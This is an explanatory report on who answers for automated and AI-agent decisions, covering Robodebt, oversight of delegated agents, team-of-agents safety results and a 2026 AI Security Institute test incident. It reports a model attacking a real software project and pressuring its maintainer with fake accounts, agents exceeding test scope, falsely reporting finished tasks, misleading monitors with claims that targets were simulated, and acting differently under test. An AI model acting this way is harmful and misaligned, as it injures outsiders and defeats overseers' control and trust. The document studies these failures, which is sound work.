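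The investigation also shows that compelling people to answer questions can make it harder to punish them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission can compel witnesses to answer, but criminal courts cannot use the key admissions it obtained. Without them, the Commission did not have enough evidence to prove offences by Withnell or Wilson beyond reasonable doubt. The victims learned more about what had happened, partly from evidence that could not support a conviction.

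### A minister who did not ask

The two inquiries disagreed about Morrison, who later became prime minister. His department had first advised that the scheme needed a change in the law, but the proposal he took to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 indicated that it did not. The Royal Commission concluded that he should have asked why the advice had changed, and that he had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking.

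The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected the Robodebt Royal Commission's findings about Morrison's conduct. The proposal was one of 51 in his department's budget submission, and the committee worked mainly from short summaries during weeks of long meetings. Morrison was not a lawyer, and the heads of two departments had signed off on the proposal. The investigators also thought that asking whether the scheme was lawful would have achieved little, because his officials would probably have assured him that it was. Morrison welcomed the Anti-Corruption Commission's findings in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026).

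By convention, Australian ministers are responsible, in the sense of answerable, for what their departments do, even when they are not personally to blame. The investigators accepted that Morrison may have been responsible to Cabinet in this sense, but held that his failure to detect the problem did not breach any personal obligation of honesty or good faith.

The argument that a question would have changed nothing is weaker than it looks, because the officials could say the same about one another, since each relied on somebody else's assurances. Dennis Thompson adjusted the ordinary test of causation to stop members of an organisation from excusing themselves in this way. Pressure of work is a better excuse, similar to that of the employee with forty seconds per file. But a minister has much more power than that employee to demand more time or better summaries, so it excuses him less.

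The investigators thought competent, independent legal advice would very probably have stopped Robodebt in the form Cabinet approved. The government has since introduced requirements to obtain such advice, as the Royal Commission recommended. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, front-line staff had also raised concerns about the scheme, but their superiors did not listen. A written legal opinion attached to a proposal is harder to ignore, and a minister who goes ahead against it cannot claim to have had no warning.

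## Who answers for AI agents whose actions nobody reviews one by one?

A minister approves a scheme like Robodebt once and doesn't read each demand for money that follows. People who use AI agents are in a similar position. An agent pursues a goal through many actions of its own instead of returning one output for approval, so there may be no single decision that an overseer could have stopped. Baum and colleagues propose that the person who puts an agent to work should answer for the rules they gave it and for how they followed up on them.

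### Too many approvals, or a report that comes too late

One example is the head of a research group who lets an AI agent manage her professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines minor requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. If it handled 30 an hour for eight hours and she took a minute to approve each one, approvals would take her four hours a day. She would save little time, and she might soon start approving items without reading them.

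The group leader could instead let the agent work and check its overall results from time to time. But suppose that over a week it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so they keep losing out to journalists and collaborators who booked earlier. The group leader regards mentoring as one of her main duties and would never have approved this pattern, but she can't see it in any single refusal. She might not see it in a monthly count of declined meetings either, and by then a student could have missed advice they needed.

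The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each had a plausible reason to ask for it. Together, these messages would spread confidential work far more widely than the group leader would allow, and she could not undo it.

### Meaningful human control

Baum and colleagues build on an account of "meaningful human control" by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The account sets two conditions, and neither requires a person to approve each action.

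The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. For example, the group leader may want to keep a manuscript private only until publication. If the agent would send it to anyone who asked, before or after publication, it doesn't track her reason.

Some reasons concern the action at hand, while others concern longer-term plans and values. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a self-driving car, which can brake and give way perfectly but still fail to reflect its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The secretary agent fails in the same way when it has a good reason for each refusal but neglects the students.

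The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track reasons that really count in favour of an action, not just whatever its user cares about. But some good reasons apply to everyone, so tracking them does not show which person is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come from a person's roles. The group leader has to protect her students' supervision because she is their supervisor. This answer works only where somebody has such a role.

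The other condition is also called tracing, though it differs from tracing blame back to an earlier failure. It requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. This may be harder to meet than it sounds, because the developer's engineers may know how the agent tends to fail but nothing about the students, and the group leader who knows the students doesn't know the software.

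### Rules before, inspection after

When a manager delegates work to a human secretary, much of what matters is never written down. The secretary has learned the norms of the profession, and the manager can ask whether they understand why a task is important. Baum and colleagues think that people can't rely on either with an AI agent, so people have to state their reasons in advance. These stated reasons form what the paper calls a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content. The table gives examples for an AI agent working as a secretary.

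| Content | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should achieve, and which aim comes first in a conflict | Keep the calendar workable, but put students ahead of press interviews |
| Limits | Which actions, data and contacts are off limits | Never send an unpublished manuscript outside the group |
| Considerations | What to weigh when no rule settles the case | Students depend on timely advice |
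| Escalation triggers | When to stop and ask a person | Ask before declining the same student twice |

The agenda has to include reasons as well as rules because no list of rules can cover every exception. The group leader may let the agent decline interview requests from journalists she doesn't know, but a request might come from a long-standing collaborator who also writes for a newspaper. An agent that has been told why the rule exists has a better chance of handling that request well.

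Baum and colleagues say that an agenda is only a statement of intent without mechanisms to make the agent follow it. Training can make the agent more responsive to reasons. Restrictions inside the system can block certain tools, and barriers outside it can limit the agent's network access or return control to a person when a warning sign appears.

After the agent has worked for a while, the group leader inspects what it did and revises the agenda. She might do this briefly at the end of each day and more thoroughly every few months. She may find that she held a commitment she had never written down, such as giving students priority. She may also find cases where the agent had to choose between two aims because she hadn't ranked them. The people affected can object too.

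A person can answer for these agents only if the software lets her express reasons and exceptions and applies her revisions quickly, without a full round of retraining. The software must also keep records that she can read across many actions, because a million separate explanations would not help her, even if each one was correct.

Baum and colleagues criticise reviews of overall patterns for coming too late, but people using their own method also learn partly from harm that has already happened. The first neglected student may lose her supervision before anyone revises the agenda. The method helps most with harms that would otherwise recur or that the group leader could have foreseen. For irreversible harms, such as leaking a manuscript, the limits have to work the first time.

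### Who answers when the secretary agent goes wrong

Suppose the group leader wrote sensible rules and read the records regularly, but the agent still exposed a confidential draft in an exchange she could not have predicted from the records. On Baum and colleagues' account, she owes the draft's author an explanation but does not deserve blame. This is the strict answerability that Kiener defends in the case of the lorry driver.

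She has no good excuse and can be blamed if she was careless, for example if she wrote nothing about students although supervising them is part of her job, or if she never opened the records. The same gap in the rules can be innocent at first and careless later. In the first week, she might reasonably say that she hadn't expected students to lose out. She can no longer say this if she reads a record that shows the pattern and changes nothing.

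In a third case, the group leader clearly prohibited sending manuscripts outside the group, but the agent sent one anyway. Perhaps the software weakened her rule, or the agent received the rule and did not follow it. The developer has to answer for either failure because it designed the mechanism that should have enforced the rule. The group leader may also have to answer to the author, and neither party's duty reduces the other's.

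The second case can be hard to tell from the third. If the group leader wrote "protect confidential work" and the agent sent a manuscript to a fellow researcher, the developer can blame her vague wording and she can blame the agent's poor judgment. To settle this, someone would need a reliable record of the agent's instructions and actions. The agent's own report may not be enough. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in which some agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not.

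Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk systems cannot meet their requirements, organisations should postpone using them. They think the evidence suggests that current agents fall short. This conclusion is demanding because it would stop a bank from letting an agent make loan decisions even if the bank wrote excellent rules.

### Empty paperwork, luck and lost time

A company could write an impressive agenda and hold monthly inspections without ever changing how its agent behaves. Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal does not prevent this, but they argue that it makes empty oversight easier to recognise, because a real agenda contains reasons and a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions. They add that people remain answerable for harm even if they completed all the paperwork. An outsider could also check whether inspections have ever led to a revision, and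 whether the agent then acted differently. If neither has happened after a year of complaints, the inspections are probably a formality.

Another objection is that the proposal makes people responsible for their luck. Suppose two group leaders write the same rules with the same care, but only one has a student with an urgent problem that the rules fail to cover. Only that leader has to explain herself to a student. Baum and colleagues accept that luck still matters, but they argue that she need not be blamed for the gap, because she has an excuse if she could not reasonably have anticipated it. People who know about the harm may still think the gap was obvious. A dated record of what she considered when she wrote the rules would help her show that it was not.

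The proposal also takes time. If the secretary agent refers 5% of its 240 daily items to the group leader, she must decide 12 herself and still inspect the rest for patterns. This is much less work than approving everything, but it is too much for someone whose employer assumes that the agent needs no attention. Baum and colleagues say that organisations must treat this time as a requirement, because an unsupported person will fail even if the software is sound. An employer that refuses to provide this time should answer for what she misses, for the same reason that a bank should answer when it gives its overseer forty seconds per file.

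The employer may also have set some of the rules. If university policy required the group leader to give funders priority over students, the university should answer for that choice. Students also need to know when an agent has declined their request and have someone to complain to, since a right to object is of little use otherwise.

### What people ask for when they delegate

Detailed rules also make it harder for people to delegate dishonesty without admitting it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked participants to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the results themselves.

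Other participants had a machine do the reporting. About 75% were honest when they had to specify what it should report for each roll, compared with 12% to 16% when they only had to choose a setting between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. The rate was between these levels when people instructed the machine by choosing examples for it to learn from.

A person who sets a dial towards profit never has to tell the agent to "report a six when the die shows a two". In Baum and colleagues' terms, this gives the agent a purpose but no limits. A manager could do the same by telling an agent to increase sales and not asking how. The experiment suggests that a vague goal is a poor excuse for the agent's actions, because some people seem to prefer vague goals when they stand to gain from cheating. However, the stakes were small, and a manager whose company keeps records of instructions may behave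 differently.

Köbis and colleagues also found that language models were much more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Prohibitions that named the particular form of cheating reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. This supports writing specific limits into an agenda, but it also supports Baum and colleagues' point that written limits are not enough.

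### When the agents work in teams

Baum and colleagues do not extend their account to agents that work together, where a task can easily end up with no agent taking responsibility for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same jobs. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, and all nine agents ran on the same Claude model.

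One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and each treatment cost $4,000. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost at least $108,000, or $1,080 per patient across all 100. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

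With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and between 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. But on another job, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A deployer therefore can't tell how safely a team will do a job from tests of a single agent or from a team's results on a different job.

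Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis job to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for these differences in behaviour. Another AI model identified the behaviours from the transcripts, and the analysis shows only an association. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

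Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The researchers had more success when the project manager made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it.

| Change to the team | Average gain in the share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
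| Written safety specification | 15.2 points |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 points |

These results fit Dennis Thompson's proposal to name people in advance to monitor an organisation's structure. But a safety lead that is an AI agent cannot compensate a patient, lose its job or face a court. Giving the agent responsibility improves the program, but the hospital that uses the program and the people who set up the team must still answer for the result. Now that this risk is known, they would also find it harder to say that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

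### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, agents acted against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute set seven models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. To see what the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

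In ten runs, agents took actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these runs involved Claude Mythos 5. The other involved a model from OpenAI. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure its human maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

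The agents' unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the institute discovered them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. Having a person approve every action would have made it hard to measure what the agents could do by themselves, so this was the kind of work for which Baum and colleagues recommend setting rules in advance.

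The institute's rules had serious gaps. The agents were told to solve the challenge, but not specifically told to avoid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. The test had no monitoring designed for it that could flag or block such actions as they happened. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge seem impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. The institute acknowledges that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

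The institute says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed explicit instructions of this kind. This partly excuses it, because any user has to rely on some of what a developer has built, but the excuse is weaker for an organisation whose job is to find out how models misbehave. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) accepts that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The institute therefore owed outsiders better protection before the test began.

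That does not excuse the developer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation without internet access and changed the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they asked it directly in the same situation, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person.

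This is a failure of tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition, because the model's behaviour stayed the same when the reasons against the attack became much stronger. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. So a clear rule would probably have helped, but the institute could not have relied on it completely. The added instruction appeared in the model's summary, and it might have carried more weight in the model's original orders.

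The incident thus resulted from both careless rules and a faulty system, and both organisations have to answer for it. The institute owed the maintainer a safer test. Anthropic owed testers and users a model that responds to evidence of harm, and the disabled filters do not fully excuse it, because developers let the institute disable them as a trusted testing partner. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Six of the seven models in this part of the investigation frequently attacked in situations where they also answered that attacking would harm real people.

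Both organisations have since given some account of what happened. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate agents safely. In its October assessment, it went further and examined what the behaviour revealed about the model. The institute notified the GitHub users the model had interacted with, and it is introducing tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved as intended. These changes are the kind of revision Baum and colleagues call for.

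Much of this accountability was voluntary, and the two organisations investigated their own conduct. They are giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts for an outside review. METR can question and judge both organisations, but whether they face consequences depends on others, such as the ministers responsible for the institute.

The investigation also found that Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead the systems that monitor a model. They cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident of its own, which concluded that the company's system for reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning made them look acceptable. An inspector who reads only an agent's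 reasons may wrongly conclude that its actions were acceptable, so inspections also need independent evidence of whom those actions affected.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

In these examples, somebody can at least be identified and questioned. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for systems where this may not be true. They would sort AI systems much as medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous a system is and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for it.

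| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Ordinary dog: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Dangerous dog: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without human control |

The owner of an ordinary dog has to correct its mistakes and compensate its victims. Under the same rule, New York City would have to put things right after its chatbot wrongly told businesses that they could take a share of their workers' tips. Dangerous dogs need closer regulation, but their owners can still be liable. Medieval England largely tolerated foxes, and the creator of a comparable AI agent might be liable only for sharing a malicious model on purpose or for extreme carelessness. Wolves were dangerous and beyond human control, so people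 set out to eliminate them.

The comparison shows why liability cannot deal with every agent, because a victim has nobody to sue if the system has no owner. But the categories depend on both the system and how people use it. Mythos 5 counts as a dangerous dog because it had an identifiable developer and tester, yet it acted against outsiders for several days without either noticing. Farrar's example of agents close to wolves is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during a security test. Those agents also had an owner, so they were more like escaped dangerous dogs.

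The Harvard group uses "domestication" to mean how well a system responds to the person or company using it, a concept that resembles the tracking condition. A system can have an accountable owner and still respond poorly, as Mythos 5 did, while a copied model with no accountable owner may do exactly what an anonymous user wants. Regulators would therefore need to assess responsiveness and ownership separately. They would also have to act before a dangerous agent loses its owner, because software that has copied itself to many computers may be hard to eliminate.

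## Should a person decide even where the machine is more accurate?

It is easy to argue for keeping people in charge of agents like those that attacked outsiders during the UK AISI test, but harder when a system makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank's AI system decides 30 of every 1,000 loan applications wrongly and its loan officers decide 50 wrongly. If the bank insists on human decisions, it makes 20 more mistakes per 1,000 applications. Having an officer work with the system may not prevent these extra mistakes, because people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone.

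### What the error rate counts

An error rate can hide who suffers from the errors. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), points out that a bank may design its system mainly to avoid risky borrowers, even if that rules out some good ones. The mistakes might then divide like this:

| | Wrongful refusals | Loans the bank should have refused | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 26 | 4 | 30 |
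| Loan officers | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The system is more accurate overall, but creditworthy applicants would do better with the officers.

Some decisions have no meaningful error rate. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that values such as mercy and public safety cannot be measured on a single scale, so there is no correct answer to check a judge's sentence against. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions rely too much on what can be quantified, which changes the nature of the decision. The law professor Aziz Huq opposes a general right to a human decision, but in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) even he would not let machines make decisions that have an ethical component or where there is nothing suitable to predict.

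The main disagreement is over decisions where both sides accept the error rate, so the rest of this comparison assumes that the 20 additional mistakes are real and as serious as the others.

### Somebody to bear the weight

Susienka thinks something is missing when a machine makes a grave decision, even if human experts would have decided the same way. Her main examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to the people in front of them. She argues that a defendant facing life in prison deserves a decision from somebody who appreciates what it means for him. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. It is part of what the philosopher Stephen Darwall named recognition respect, which every human moral agent can claim by being one. In her view, an AI system can't show this respect because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.

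An innocent defendant might reply that he would rather be freed by a machine than imprisoned by a thoughtful judge. Susienka holds that the loss occurs whether or not the machine is accurate, but accepts that people may still decide that AI is the best option in some cases. She also would not stop someone from choosing an AI judge, for example after suffering biased treatment from human ones. Her argument gives a reason to value human decisions, but does not show that they are worth 20 more mistakes per thousand.

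Huq doubts that human decisions are always more respectful than a machine's. An official in a busy welfare office may judge an applicant in a minute, or take a dislike to her. He suggests that an impersonal machine might be less humiliating for people who already face stigma. This is a good objection to hurried officials, but they, like the machine, don't bear the weight of their decisions in Susienka's sense.

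Susienka holds that someone who reports an AI system's conclusion without endorsing it as their own has not acted as a moral agent. The same is true of an employee who confirms the system's output in forty seconds. Susienka doubts that giving reviewers the power to override the system would change much, since they face pressure to agree with it.

A reviewer who really decides will sometimes overrule the system, and each time he either corrects a mistake or makes a new one. Suppose he overrules it in 40 of the 1,000 cases and is right in 15 of them. He corrects 15 mistakes and adds 25, so the total rises from 30 to 40. Huq cites studies in which probation officers made risk assessments less accurate by overruling them. He also points to American federal judges, whose differences in sentencing grew sharply after the Supreme Court freed them from binding guidelines in 2005. More variation does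 not by itself prove that more sentences were wrong.

A reviewer can avoid both problems by studying the whole file, asking whether he could defend the decision as his own, and overruling the system only when he has strong grounds. This takes far longer than forty seconds, so it makes most sense for decisions about matters such as liberty and health, which Susienka considers most likely to need protection. She would leave the exact list to public debate.

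### The habit of taking responsibility

Susienka also worries about the people who stop deciding. She borrows the phrase "effective responsibility" from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies decay when citizens no longer feel that their contribution matters. A judge who sentences people must keep asking whether the law is a good one, and fewer people may ask that if a machine applies the law.

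This is a prediction, and Susienka offers no measurement of how quickly the habit fades. It would also be unfair to make 20 people suffer wrong decisions mainly so that officials can practise their judgment. But the bank could keep its officers in practice by having them decide one application in ten, chosen at random. The expected increase would then be two mistakes per thousand applications instead of 20.

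### Judging the single case

The computer scientist Reuben Binns has defended human judgment on grounds of individual justice, the idea that decision-makers should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. The shopkeeper whom the bank marked down because of her wholesaler can complain that she was not assessed this way. Susienka makes the same complaint: "I deserve a judgment about my case".

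Huq answers that people also generalise. A loan officer who trusts applicants with steady jobs is relying on how such people usually behave, and a machine can also take individual details into account. Laws often specify which facts count, so an official could not consider others. This reply is weaker where officials have discretion. The branch managers who saw applicants refused because of bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster knew something relevant that the system seemed not to take into account.

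Huq accepts a narrower version of the argument, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now. A friend who looks at it has a different kind of evidence, because what she believes depends on what the screen shows. If courts punished people on the owner's kind of evidence, the punishment would not depend on what those people had done, so it would not deter them. Statistics may therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether somebody committed a crime. Huq sees no such problem with using them for predictions, such as those in bail decisions.

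### A right to a good machine

Huq mainly argues against the idea that one victim of a machine's mistake shows the need for human decisions. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when a conscientious employee looked into it.

Cases like Taylor's give an incomplete picture. Suppose the bank's system and its officers make their mistakes independently. The officers would then correctly decide 28 or 29 of the 30 cases that the system gets wrong, but they would wrongly decide 48 or 49 of the cases that it gets right. Those 48 or 49 people never learn that an officer would have decided their case wrongly, so they can't report cases like Taylor's.

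Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment and found far fewer defective pipes for the same number of attempts.

For decisions by the state, Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet common standards of performance in its industry, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. He would enforce the right mainly by testing whole systems. Fixing a fault in the data helps everyone it affects, rather than just the one person whose refusal is reversed.

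This may be little comfort to a person whom a good system has wrongly refused. Huq replies that an error does not by itself wrong anyone, since even criminal courts accept some risk of convicting the innocent. But courts also let convicted people appeal, even though verdicts are usually right. An applicant also cannot tell whether a system is well calibrated, so Huq's right would protect her only if an independent body with access to the system tested it.

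### Relief from tragic choices

Some philosophers see an advantage in having nobody responsible for a decision. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, discusses choices where every option leaves a duty unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients fails the other whichever she chooses, and may always regret it.

Danaher describes three ways to cope with a tragic choice. People can convince themselves that it was not tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the result. Handing it to another person only moves the burden. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at disturbing posts so that users don't have to. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but Danaher thinks this relieves people only if nobody then traces the responsibility back to them. He would therefore leave some responsibility gaps open.

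Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to consider reliable. It doesn't help to decide who should assess loans, because refusing a creditworthy applicant is an ordinary mistake. The argument fits the allocation of a hospital's budget better.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine allocate the money are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher answers that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it would not be, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field. He adds that people should not bear responsibility for the outcomes of tragic choices. But if that is true, others could stop blaming the doctor without giving her a machine. Danaher's best response is that guilt and blame are hard habits to break and machines might help.

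People could also abuse the argument. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for cases where someone obscures their own responsibility by letting a technology act and uses it to deflect demands for an account. Danaher would guard against this by requiring people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. That discussion would have to cover earlier decisions too. If managers saved money by buying too few ventilators, the doctor faces a tragic choice, but the managers may still be to blame for it.

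### Sparing people from doing wrong

In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) defend responsibility gaps without relying on tragic choices. They imagine a government choosing whether officials or an equally accurate AI system should decide applications for financial aid. Either would wrongly turn some people down. If officials decide, they will also be responsible for those wrongs, which Mainz and colleagues think is bad for the officials themselves.

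Wronging an applicant can be bad for officials because they may face blame or lose their jobs. Mainz and colleagues argue that it is bad for them even without such consequences. They describe a parent whose daughter, Anna, has been in a fight in which one girl attacked and the other only defended herself. Even if nobody will ever find out who attacked whom, the parent has reason to hope that Anna was not the attacker. By the same reasoning, an official's life goes worse if she wrongs an applicant, whether or not anyone notices.

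A natural objection is that automation also takes away officials' chance to do right. Mainz and colleagues reply that avoiding wrong may matter more, and that officials could be wrong more often than right. They calculate the case of someone who decides correctly only 40% of the time, with 10 points for each right decision and −10 for each wrong one:

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

A machine would score 0, because nobody is responsible for its decisions. With the bank's figures, however, the same calculation favours the loan officers:

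0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9

The machine would be the better choice only if a wrong decision counted more than 19 times as much as a right one. Many of the officers' errors would also be honest mistakes, which need not involve wrongdoing.

Mainz and colleagues claim only to have found one reason for automation, which other reasons may outweigh. They also say it holds only if responsibility gaps exist, which is disputed. Even if they do exist, the reason is weak, because the applicants' interest in a correct decision, and in having someone who must answer for a wrong one, matters more than sparing officials the possibility of doing wrong.

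### A decision, an explanation or an appeal

People who ask for human involvement may want a person to make the decision, explain it or reconsider it. These remedies have different drawbacks.

| Remedy | What a refused applicant gets | Effect on the number of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Somebody weighed her case before refusing her | 20 more per thousand if officers decide every case |
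| Human explanation | Somebody tells her what counted against her and how to challenge it | None directly |
| Human appeal | Somebody reconsiders her case and any new facts | Depends on who appeals and how well the reviewer judges |

An explanation is the easiest remedy to provide, and it gives the applicant some of the recognition that Susienka wants, because she cares about how people communicate decisions as well as how they make them. But an officer who didn't make the decision can't give reasons of his own for it. Huq suggests that another program may sometimes explain an algorithm's output better than a person could. In that case, the officer would contribute mainly by listening and recognising when the applicant has information that the system lacks.

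An appeal lets the bank act on what she knows. But Huq warns in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* that appeals can also add mistakes. For example, if mostly wealthy parents challenge their children's exam grades, a fallible reviewer may raise some grades that were correct.

Whether appeals reduce the total number of mistakes depends on the reviewer's accuracy and on the share of people appealing who were wrongly refused. If the bank's reviewer decides 95% of appeals correctly, that share has to exceed 5%. If he decides only 70% correctly, which is possible if most appeals are close calls, it has to exceed 30%. The bank can estimate both his accuracy and the share by having a second reviewer re-examine a sample of appeals. It can also do more to help people with good grounds to appeal, so that success depends less on wealth or persistence.

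Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that the GDPR's right to human intervention does not specify how good the intervention must be. Huq asks whether a reviewer has to decide the case afresh or only check that the bank followed its procedure. If the procedure itself allowed the faulty record, only a fresh decision would have helped Catherine Taylor.

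For ordinary loans, the best combination is probably a tested system, an officer who explains its decisions, and an appeal process that allows new facts. The case for a human decision is stronger in criminal sentencing, where the error rate is less meaningful and the decision is more serious.

### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give such systems decision-making power. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman opposed this, warning against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans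 to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He thinks no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimate government or people's right to decide their own future. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

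Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern people, which he opposes, and letting it carry out tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports his view that more independence for AI is often desirable in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and "will save a lot of lives". The distinction is clear for those examples but not for a welfare agency's AI system, because checking an application is a task but refusing someone housing is also an act of government.

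As AI systems become more capable, insisting that a person decide would lead to more additional mistakes. If a future system made one mistake per thousand decisions and people still made 50, there would be 49 additional mistakes instead of 20. But somebody has to be able to confirm the system's error rate. Auditors can re-examine a sample of the bank's refusals and count the mistakes, and the bank can go back to its loan officers if there are too many. Auditors could not check decisions they were unable to understand, and a society that had let AI govern it might be unable to take the power back.

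## How does human accountability compare with technical safeguards?

Auditors can count a bank's wrongful refusals only after applicants have received them. The bank can also build safeguards into the AI system so that fewer bad recommendations reach anyone. These technical safeguards work faster than people and can cover every application, but they cannot justify a refusal to an ombudsman or compensate an applicant for a lost lease. Most organisations use both technical safeguards and human accountability, and how much safety the combination adds depends largely on whether each catches the errors the other misses.

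### Six technical safeguards in a bank

Training shapes the system before anyone uses it. If the bank's system wrongly refuses self-employed applicants, the developer can add more of their repayment records to the training data. This corrects every later decision at once, which no reviewer can do. However, the effects of training may not last in unfamiliar situations. The models in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test had been trained to behave well, but they still went beyond their task in ten runs.

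Developers also test a system before release, for example on old loan applications whose outcome they know. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that such tests do not always predict how a system will behave in use. One reason is that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A simple scoring program can't do this, but its test results can still mislead the bank if the economy changes.

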